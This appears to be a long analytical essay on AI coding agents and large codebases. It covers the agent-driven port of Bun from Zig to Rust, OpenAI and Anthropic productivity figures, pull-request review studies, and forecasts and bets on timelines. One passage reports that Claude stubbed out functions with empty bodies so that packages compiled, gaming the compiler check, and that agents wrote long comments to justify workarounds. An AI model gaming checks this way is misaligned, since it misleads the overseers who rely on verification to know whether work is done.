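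Sumner did it in 11 days in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so he is reporting on his employer's model, as he states at the start of his account.

He ran about 50 workflows, loops in Claude Code that hand out work to many agents. Typically one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that some code, which had compiled without errors, passed a library memory that Rust would release immediately and the library would release again later.

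The port went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
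3. They split the program into about 100 packages and worked through roughly 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got each of Bun's commands to run.
5. They repaired failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

According to Sumner's hourly figures, commits on 4 May, the first day of translation, added about 796,000 lines. Most of the remaining time went into making the code compile and pass the tests.

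The test suite could verify the port because it is written in TypeScript and checks Bun from outside, so it runs on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first run on the company's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later. Sumner checked that the tests were actually running before he merged the port on 14 May, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

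Agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Stress tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times.

In the third stage, Claude made packages compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones. This passed verification because the compiler was the verifier at that point, and empty functions compile. Agents also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours. When agents produced bad code, he generally changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

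The port used 690 million output tokens and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. At 10 tokens a line, the million lines in the final change are about 10 million tokens, so the agents generated roughly 69 tokens for every one they kept, compared with about 140 for the C compiler. The other tokens went into reasoning, reviews, tool calls and rewriting, and neither team got its program right by writing it once.

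### How many lines?

Published counts of the port range from 535,496 lines to more than a million, mainly because they measure different things. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* describes the port on 9 May, after six days, when 99.8% of the tests passed. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts from the commit history. In the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*, cracauer@ gives separate totals for each language. *Bun 1.4* gives rounded figures that exclude comments.

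| Count | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 | Sumner | Zig, without comments |
| 574,563 | cracauer@ | Zig, code only |
| 711,112 | cracauer@ | Zig, all lines |
| about 682,000 | *Bun 1.4* | Rust, without comments that AI wrote |
| 732,281 | cracauer@ | Rust, code only |
| 929,213 | cracauer@ | Rust, all lines |
| 960,000 | devtake | The port after six days |
| 1,009,272 | Sumner | Lines that the merged change added |
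| about 780,000 | Sumner | Rust in July 2026 |

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* gives a total of 1,009,257 lines, almost the same as Sumner's, and counts them all as Rust. But the total for a merged change normally includes every added line, even in documents and configuration, which probably explains most of the 80,000-line difference from the forum's 929,213. The two counts of Zig code differ by 7%, perhaps because they cover different files. Counted the same way, the code grew 27% in the port, from about 575,000 lines to 732,000. Sumner doesn't say whether his July figure includes comments. If it does, the program had shrunk considerably since May; if not, it had grown by about 7%.

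Accounts also differ on the number of compiler errors. Sumner gives 16,000 twice, so the figure of about 1,600 in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* is probably a mistake.

### Defects and changes after the port

By 8 July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion (a check that some condition holds) runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent the agents used disappears from the version users install, along with any work done inside it. One such assertion added a file to the list of files that Bun's development server reloads after an edit, so reloading failed for some users even though it worked in the developers' version.

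Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. An exact reference helps only on the inputs and builds that someone compares, and the suite's 1.4 million checks had missed all 19 faults.

Both people and agents made the fixes. In the week of the merge, the team patched 36 security problems that an attacker could reach, according to the commit digest *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). The digest does not separate problems that the port introduced from older ones. *Cross-compiled macOS builds and hardening land* (2026), from late May, lists a further pass under Sumner's account that tightened checks in 36 parts of the program. In early June, *Crash fixes and Bun internals hardening* (2026) credits one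 crash fix to robobun, apparently an automated account, and a network connection fix to a developer's account.

We can't tell from account names alone who wrote the code, since a developer can submit an agent's work. Sumner describes a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which reproduces and fixes it. People then review the fix. After 100 billion runs, this process had led to about 15 changes. The team had also completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and dealt with the findings.

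Outsiders have also tested the result. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. The database company Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, read the same file repeatedly with both versions. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes of memory at around the 96th reading, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 readings. After Prisma paused and resumed a machine, database connections got stuck in the older versions but recovered in the Rust version.

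Prisma still wants people to audit the code's unsafe blocks, where Rust's compiler doesn't enforce its usual memory rules. About 4% of the Rust code was in such blocks in July. The maintainers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, deprecated support for Bun, citing the AI-assisted rewrite and security risks, according to backlist's *yt-dlp deprecates Bun support after the Rust rewrite*.

Developers have kept changing the ported program. Bun's own release notes for version 1.4, the first in Rust, claim over 2,900 fixed issues, but this count covers everything since version 1.3.0, including work on the Zig code. They also report that Bun passes 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the older program it aims to replace, after rewrites of the parts that handle web traffic. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) lists 202 fixed issues and several large additions, such as support for a newer web protocol in Bun's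 server. One web application used 1,303 megabytes of memory when idle under the last Zig version, 222 under version 1.4.0 and 142 under 1.4.1.

Bun thus has a longer record of later modification than the compiler or the browser. It also had a better start, because Sumner had asked for a translation that followed the original Zig closely. He reports that the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig code for his team. The port kept the design that he and his colleagues had developed since 2021, along with what Naur would call their theory of it. The agents that wrote the C compiler had to devise most of its structure themselves, and they had trouble extending it.

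### Projects that nobody writes about

Devtake reported that on 9 May, five days before the merge, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" he would throw the code away. If he had, the port would probably be known only as a brief anecdote, and the detailed July account might not exist.

Some failures are on record because a later attempt succeeded. Cursor's first attempts to build a browser used a single agent and failed, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later company post. Carlini's account mentions earlier Claude models that couldn't finish the compiler. A company has less reason to describe a project that it abandons. Cursor's original list of experiments also included a copy of Excel with 1.6 million lines, which a summary by d3dev marks as ongoing. The list doesn't indicate whether the copy works.

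Suppose that companies try 20 projects of this size and that each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

A few published successes are therefore compatible with a success rate far below the 80% that the engineering-complexity milestone requires. Estimating the rate would require a company to announce its projects before starting them and report on every one.

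### What the reference contributed

| Project | Exact reference | Human direction | Later modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | GCC and existing test suites | Design outline, tests and harness | New features often broke old ones |
| Cursor's browser | None, but web standards and reference images | Instructions before each run | Experiment only |
| Cursor's move to React | The existing editor and its tests | Few details published | Awaiting review in January 2026 |
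| Bun port | The Zig version and its tests | One engineer, for most of 11 days | Two releases by September 2026 |

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Paul Dix, co-founder of the database company InfluxData, argues that calling the port easy because the agents "had an oracle to compare against" undersells the achievement. He says that AI can produce highly complex software and keep refining it until it works, given a verification system and proper direction.

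The opposing view is that the reference did the hardest part of the job, because it defined what the program should do and exposed mistakes that the agents would otherwise have missed. Carlini's work on the kernel supports this, since his 16 agents made little progress together until they could use GCC to find which files were wrong. A forecast by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence also suggests that a precise target matters a lot. In February 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about 12 hours, she thought that agents could already do extremely well-specified work of more than 100 hours, such as the browser, the compiler and the port of a large game.

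The projects are hard to compare partly because the later ones used newer models. The browser had the loosest reference and the weakest results, but it also used the oldest models, and Lin was studying how to coordinate agents rather than trying to finish a product. Bun had the strictest reference and the newest model.

For part of the work on the billing program, the company could use the old version as an exact reference, running both versions on three years of dollar invoices and investigating every difference. This would catch most regressions that affect existing customers. But it would miss the error in the nightly report, which would appear only with the first payment in yen. Someone would have to decide what the report should show in that case and write a test for it. These checks are the verification system in Dix's condition, and building them may be most of the work for a change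 like this.

Bun's later development would be stronger evidence for Dix if agents did most of it, but the release notes don't give the agents' share of the work or describe how closely people directed them. Node.js, through its tests, served as a reference for much of that work, so the informative cases are the features with no counterpart in another program.

A direct test would be to repeat a port like Bun's with half of the test suite hidden from the agents. If the finished program passed nearly as many of the hidden tests as of the visible ones, the agents would have got most of the behaviour right by reading the old code, and the tests would matter less than the opposing view assumes. A large gap would mean that the agents had corrected their work only where a test revealed a fault. Neither result would measure how much Sumner contributed. He had written the original program, and he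 spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. A company whose billing engineers have left could buy the same agents, but nobody there would know the billing program well enough to direct them as he did.

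## Measurements from companies and public repositories

Suppose a coding agent makes the currency change to the billing program and submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can read before anyone merges it. The engineer who asked for the change notices that the nightly report will add yen to dollars. She tells the agent, it fixes the report, and she merges the result. The company can now record both that it merged a pull request in which AI wrote every line and that the agent didn't finish the job on its own. Most published figures about agents at work are like the first record, so they measure what agents and people achieve together, after human review has corrected mistakes like this one.

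### Unaided tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the most direct figures on what agents finish without help. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, as the table shows. The table's figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

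| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving software runs finished models for users. Of the items in the table, it is the most like the billing program, because other people depend on it every day. The low rate may also mean that these tasks are longer or harder than the rest.

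OpenAI made these measurements itself. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks were uncertain. A 46% success rate among the other 70 would mean about 32 successes, and the rate for all 100 could be from 32% to 62%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where no test covers the work, as with the nightly report. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar. If nobody has found the mistake when the agent classifies the task, the task probably counts as a success.

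The September and November figures measure slightly different things. In September, a task could count as successful even if a researcher had stepped in, as happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The November rates are for agents working alone.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in that choice. Only a very large change in the mix of tasks could explain the whole rise. For example, if agents consistently completed 60% of routine tasks and 20% of awkward ones, the routine share would have had to grow from about 8% to 65%. The September edition describes a shift in the other direction, towards higher-level and longer tasks.

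### Whose hours?

METR's formula for time horizons allows a rough comparison with benchmarks. If the October rates of 46% and 35% apply to tasks of three and six hours, the formula gives a slope (β) of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's own tasks was 3 hours 6 minutes, about eleven times as long.

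In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gets a similar figure of 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, even after adjusting it upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He gets 9 minutes from Google's data on its own use of AI. He finds that these figures are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons other people have extrapolated for the newest models, and concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

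Part of the difference comes from whose working time each estimate uses. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task that takes that person 17 minutes could take a newcomer nearly three hours. The gap with Claude Mythos Preview would then almost disappear, and Naam's gaps would shrink to three or four times. But a company that wants its billing program maintained would compare an agent with its own engineers, so the shorter horizon is the relevant one for that purpose. On the same curve, an agent would complete a 170-hour project about 6% of the time, though this extrapolates to tasks more than 20 times as long as any OpenAI reported.

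Agents' unaided success on ordinary work at least doubled in seven months, which is evidence that benchmark gains carry over to a company's own code, but it doesn't show that the gains came from extending existing methods. Infobae reported that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and said they had developed some of the central ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these ideas amounted to a new method.

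An agent can be valuable long before it is reliable. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. The median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices. Someone who can recognise a bad result loses little when an attempt fails, particularly when several agents are running at once.

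### The share of code that Claude wrote

In June 2026, Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure excludes code that engineers rejected, so it does not measure how often Claude succeeds without help. If engineers discarded three of Claude's attempts for every one they kept, and told Claude how to correct that one, its unaided success rate would be zero. Its share of the merged code would still be 100%, the same as if it had got everything right at the first attempt.

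The share also depends on working habits, since it rises when an engineer dictates a three-line repair to Claude instead of typing it. A rising share shows that engineers find it easier to work through Claude than to write code themselves, a change since 2025, but it doesn't measure autonomy.

Outside evidence suggests that people still direct most of the work. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff said that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

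Employees gave a much higher figure for themselves. In informal polls, they put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers those polls very weak evidence, partly because individual speed doesn't translate directly into company speed. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go

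1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check METR's judgement properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

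### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed code through review and for a short time afterwards. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers could use Cursor and later Claude Code without a spending limit, and by the end of the period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

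| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but other things at the company changed over the same months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 percentage points of it came immediately, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. The size of the effect remains uncertain because early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues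 and nobody assigned the tools at random.

The share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. Some of the unmerged pull requests may be failures by agents, and others may be experiments that took little effort and that nobody would have tried before. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely to be merged as the others.

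The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise either. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss the fault in the nightly report, because it could surface months later and an engineer would then repair the report instead of undoing the whole change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture production failures or how easy the code is to maintain.

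Human review could have hidden agents' failures more easily early in the study than at the end. Multiplying the rows of the table gives about 8 pull requests per developer per month with a reviewer's written comment before the target, and about 9 in April 2026. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 2 to 14. People's capacity for careful review barely grew, and AI tools reviewed much of the extra code. The flat failure figures are therefore more impressive than they would be under full review, if they can detect the failures. The company could learn much more by saving the version that an agent first declared finished and comparing it with the version that developers merged, which would show how much work people were doing.

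The most relevant result for large programs is that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The company has about 6.5 million lines of code in more than 1,000 repositories, or roughly 6,500 lines (65,000 tokens) per repository on average. An agent could read a whole repository of that size. The company's original core, which dates from 2012, is probably far larger.

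This pattern fits the view that agents lack a maintainer's experience, since an old program contains more decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of technology and age. They note that the result fits an earlier field study by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced developers of mature open-source projects were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025.

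### More code and few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether more coding activity leads to more software that people use. MIT Sloan described their findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled.

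Agents' unreliability is one possible explanation. If engineers have to check and repair everything, writing code faster moves the delay to the next stage. *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at Gearset, cites a survey by the code-checking company Sonar in which 38% of developers said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Gearset sells software that controls releases, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It is also possible that each release contains more changes, or that developers are writing code that few people want. Since people decide what to release, these figures don't measure how often an agent's work was wrong before someone caught it.

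### Agents in public repositories

Anyone can examine what agents submit to public projects. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, the AIDev collection holds more than 456,000 pull requests that Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code made over six months in more than 61,000 repositories. That is an average of seven or eight per repository, so the collection is much better evidence about single changes than about long series of changes.

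Studies reviewed by He and colleagues found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's but merge the accepted ones sooner. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that projects merged pull requests from all five agents it examined faster than people's, and that those from four of the agents received more comments. Maintainers merged Codex's changes fastest, perhaps because developers gave Codex simpler and better-defined tasks. Differences between agents in merge speed or acceptance could therefore be mostly due to the tasks they received.

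The reasons maintainers refuse patches matter as much as the refusal rate, because a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that an agent caused a regression. When METR asked maintainers to judge benchmark patches, they refused some for faults, but they also refused working code for its style. In an open project, a maintainer may also turn down a sound change because nobody asked for it or because another contributor had already made it.

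Acceptance is equally hard to interpret, because changes are often merged without review by anyone but the contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source pull requests that people made with the help of AI, and found that 79.0% of those merged had received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributor may have checked the code carefully, or may have merged it as soon as the tests passed. Contributors who had written little of a project's code also got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

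Reviewers' attention has declined similarly in AI developers' projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI, compared with 90% at the company that He and colleagues studied. Much of the difference could be AI-assisted code that left no trace, in which case the supposedly human comparison group contains a lot of AI work.

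It is even harder to find out how long defects last. He and colleagues cite one study in which developers rewrote agents' code more often than people's, and another in which AI-generated code added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage when new developers extended code that others had written with AI. Frequent rewriting could mean that people find defects quickly, or only that young projects change quickly.

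A short data-collection period also misses most defects that take a long time to surface. Suppose people discover hidden defects at a constant rate, so that they find half within a year. If agents introduce defects steadily over six months, people will have found only about 15% of them by then. The changes containing the other 85% would look successful. This affects studies of human code as well, but the bias is worse for agents if fewer people read their code or remember how it was meant to behave.

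### Three engineers

Engineers who use agents daily disagree about how much of this matters. Thorsten Ball, who works at Amp, a company that makes a coding agent, describes agents that release software to customers, monitor the rollout, read logs, switch features on and investigate database problems. He says they can do everything he can except write to the database. He thinks Amp's most important change this year is that its staff ask agents for "irrefutable proof" that the agents' work is correct.

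Ball's account is good evidence that a software team will trust agents with a live product, but weaker evidence that agents are reliable, because he gives no number of failures and his employer sells agents. A reader who had stopped checking agents' code line by line asked what would prove that a change has the right structure. Proof that yen payments work, for example, would not show whether the code uses the shared currency type or forty scattered checks. Another reader pointed out that switching on a feature can send database writes through code that has never handled real customers, so the one restriction is looser than it seems.

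LeadDev's *The autonomous codebase* (2026), by an employee of the code-search company Sourcegraph, presents the opposite view. The writer thinks agents have mastered turning a request into a pull request, but still dreads any substantial change to Sourcegraph's own large repository, and hears the same complaint from engineering leaders every week. For example, an agent can't warn them that another department's repository, which it never opened, uses the library it just changed. The nightly report describes the same problem inside a single program.

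The article is paid content, and Sourcegraph sells the cross-repository search that the writer recommends. The complaint is still useful evidence about where work gets stuck in companies with thousands of repositories. The claim that new models barely help is an impression, and it conflicts with BOBA-Bench, where successive Claude Opus models completed many more chains. The proposed remedy is less radical than the diagnosis, because better search and small agents that start automatically when something changes would extend current methods by putting a new harness around the same models.

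harendra (2026) took a position between the two in July, on the mailing list for developers of GHC, the main compiler for the language Haskell. In harendra's experience, language models are bad at building abstractions and at reusing code, so they duplicate it and make programs bloated. They can still make a good programmer very productive if the programmer looks after the overall design and quickly reviews the local details that the model fills in. harendra gives no counts and names no model, but the complaint matches the duplicated code that researchers measured in SlopCodeBench. harendra also expects programmers to care less about good structure once a model can cope with the tangle for them. If that happens, the human code that agents have so far had the advantage of starting from will get worse as well.

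## Forecasts, bets and the time a new method would take

harendra's expectation that programmers will stop caring about structure is a prediction, and nobody can check it yet. Other forecasters have attached dates and probabilities to their predictions, so we can compare their claims with later events. In April 2025 two groups of them disagreed about whether changing a large program is just a bigger version of what models already do.

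### Three months or eleven

Lifland and Jurkovic divided the route to a superhuman coder into steps and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates for the same steps. The table gives the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects on small programs | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
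| The same on large programs | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| The same without tests or a precise description | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected agents to manage month-long projects on small programs sooner than either Lifland or Jurkovic did, but they expected other steps to take longer. Schwarz lists these steps, which add up to 39 extra months. Large programs account for 8 of these months, missing feedback for 14, and cost, speed and unforeseen difficulties for the rest.

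Lifland based his three-month estimate on METR's tasks. An eight-hour task involves modifying about 250 lines in files that total about 500 lines, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that both numbers grow in proportion to task length. The engineering-complexity milestone doubles the modified lines and multiplies file size by 25. Lifland thought the modified lines mattered more, so he counted the two changes together as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, and he halved this because nothing else about the task gets harder at the same time.

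A weakness of this calculation is that in METR's tasks an agent modifies about half of the code in the files it opens, while in the milestone it modifies about 4%. The trend is therefore weak evidence about the hard part of the currency change, which is keeping almost everything else working. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that METR's tasks favour work that requires little knowledge of existing code. Jurkovic gave the same reasoning as Lifland, so their matching estimates should count as one.

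FutureSearch's forecasters objected that there were few data points and that developers might struggle to produce synthetic data for changes this large. They didn't derive their own estimate of 11 months from a trend either. The two groups' ranges overlap heavily. Lifland's interval implies about an 18% chance that the step takes 11 months or more, and FutureSearch's implies roughly a one-in-eight chance that it takes three months or less. A single outcome could therefore favor one forecast without refuting the other.

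They disagreed more about work without feedback. Lifland started from an easier problem, the loss of best-of-k, in which a harness runs an agent several times and keeps the highest-scoring attempt. He increased his estimate of that loss because vague tasks bring many other difficulties, then reduced it because large projects already involve poor feedback. He admitted that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

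Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, developers can hardly build an AI system for it in much less time, since people may need that long to produce training examples or check results. But many people can prepare examples at once, so this argument supports a minimum delay but doesn't explain an 18-month one. The milestone's projects also take one month, not six. The FutureSearch forecasters had better evidence from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which an agent can check its current score at any time. Agents checked it 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it 3.4 times. Agents that rely this much on a score should do worse without one, and by a larger margin than people.

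### What the forecasters have changed since

Nobody can score the forecasts of 3 and 11 months for large programs yet, because those months start only once agents can complete month-long projects. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon in spring 2026 was about 3 hours, and a month-long project takes 170. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 170 hours in about 23 months, in early 2028.

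Indirect evidence favours each group on a different point. The port of Bun supports the claim in the title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), that agents can handle an enormous number of lines when they have an exact reference. That counts against the idea that size alone requires a new method. But agents succeed less often on sequences of changes when nobody tells them what they have broken, which fits FutureSearch's view that missing feedback is the larger obstacle. Success rates on RoadmapBench fall as tasks get larger, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, since bigger changes also take longer. A better test would keep the requested change the same and vary only the amount of surrounding code that has to keep working.

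Both groups have moved their dates for the final goal. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025. During that year he and his colleagues moved towards FutureSearch's later dates, and by January 2026 his median was early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved to late 2029. In April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, Lifland to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo to mid-2028, according to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These newer dates are for an "automated coder", a slightly easier target, which means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. FutureSearch's author also moved from 2032 to 2031 in April 2026.

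Their reasons had little to do with large programs. Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to the popularity of coding agents. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. FutureSearch's author mostly cited clashes between Anthropic and the US government and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster who moves a date by a year for such reasons hasn't necessarily changed their mind about the figures of 3 and 11 months.

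In August 2026 AI Futures added a forecast that doesn't depend on time horizons. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, an automated coder corresponds to U and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D, which give a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be about 44 months, until 2030. Forecasts based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the parameters for all three forecasts, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

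Extrapolations of this kind can't show whether a new method is necessary. METR's trend already includes one new method, large-scale reinforcement learning, and extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding others if they need them. Lifland now thinks his 2025 median forecast of 2030 looks more accurate than the December 2028 forecast his group's model gave at the time. He also adds time for data bottlenecks, because the current model assumes that data improves alongside algorithms. He expects these bottlenecks to matter most where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, a concern similar to FutureSearch's original worry about 20,000-line changes.

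### How earlier predictions turned out

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a hand-picked set of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. People who make bold near-term predictions tend to expect a lot, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, which Taylor marked false in the relevant sense. Another forecaster expected research on learning during use to produce, within six months, a small model as good as GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights and so had effectively no context limit. This was also false, but it is only one prediction about continual learning, and its deadline was short.

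Predictions about the length of tasks models can complete have done better, and some were too cautious. Taylor's collection includes a forecast by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Models passed that mark at a 50% success rate in February, when METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but they were still far short of it at 80%. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, slower than the four-month doubling time AI Futures now uses. He also expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be faster.

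A forecaster can predict benchmark scores accurately and still misjudge what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect scores to rise quickly can still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they distrust benchmarks as a measure of it. Someone who thinks that maintaining a large program requires a new method could therefore have predicted every score in METR's table correctly.

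### A bet on bug-free code

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet about ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The software task requires a system to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language specification or in conversation with a non-expert. Programs that merely join existing libraries together don't count.

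At these stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. According to the text of the bet, the odds reflect his confidence and should not be read as a sign of doubt on Marcus's part. But on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

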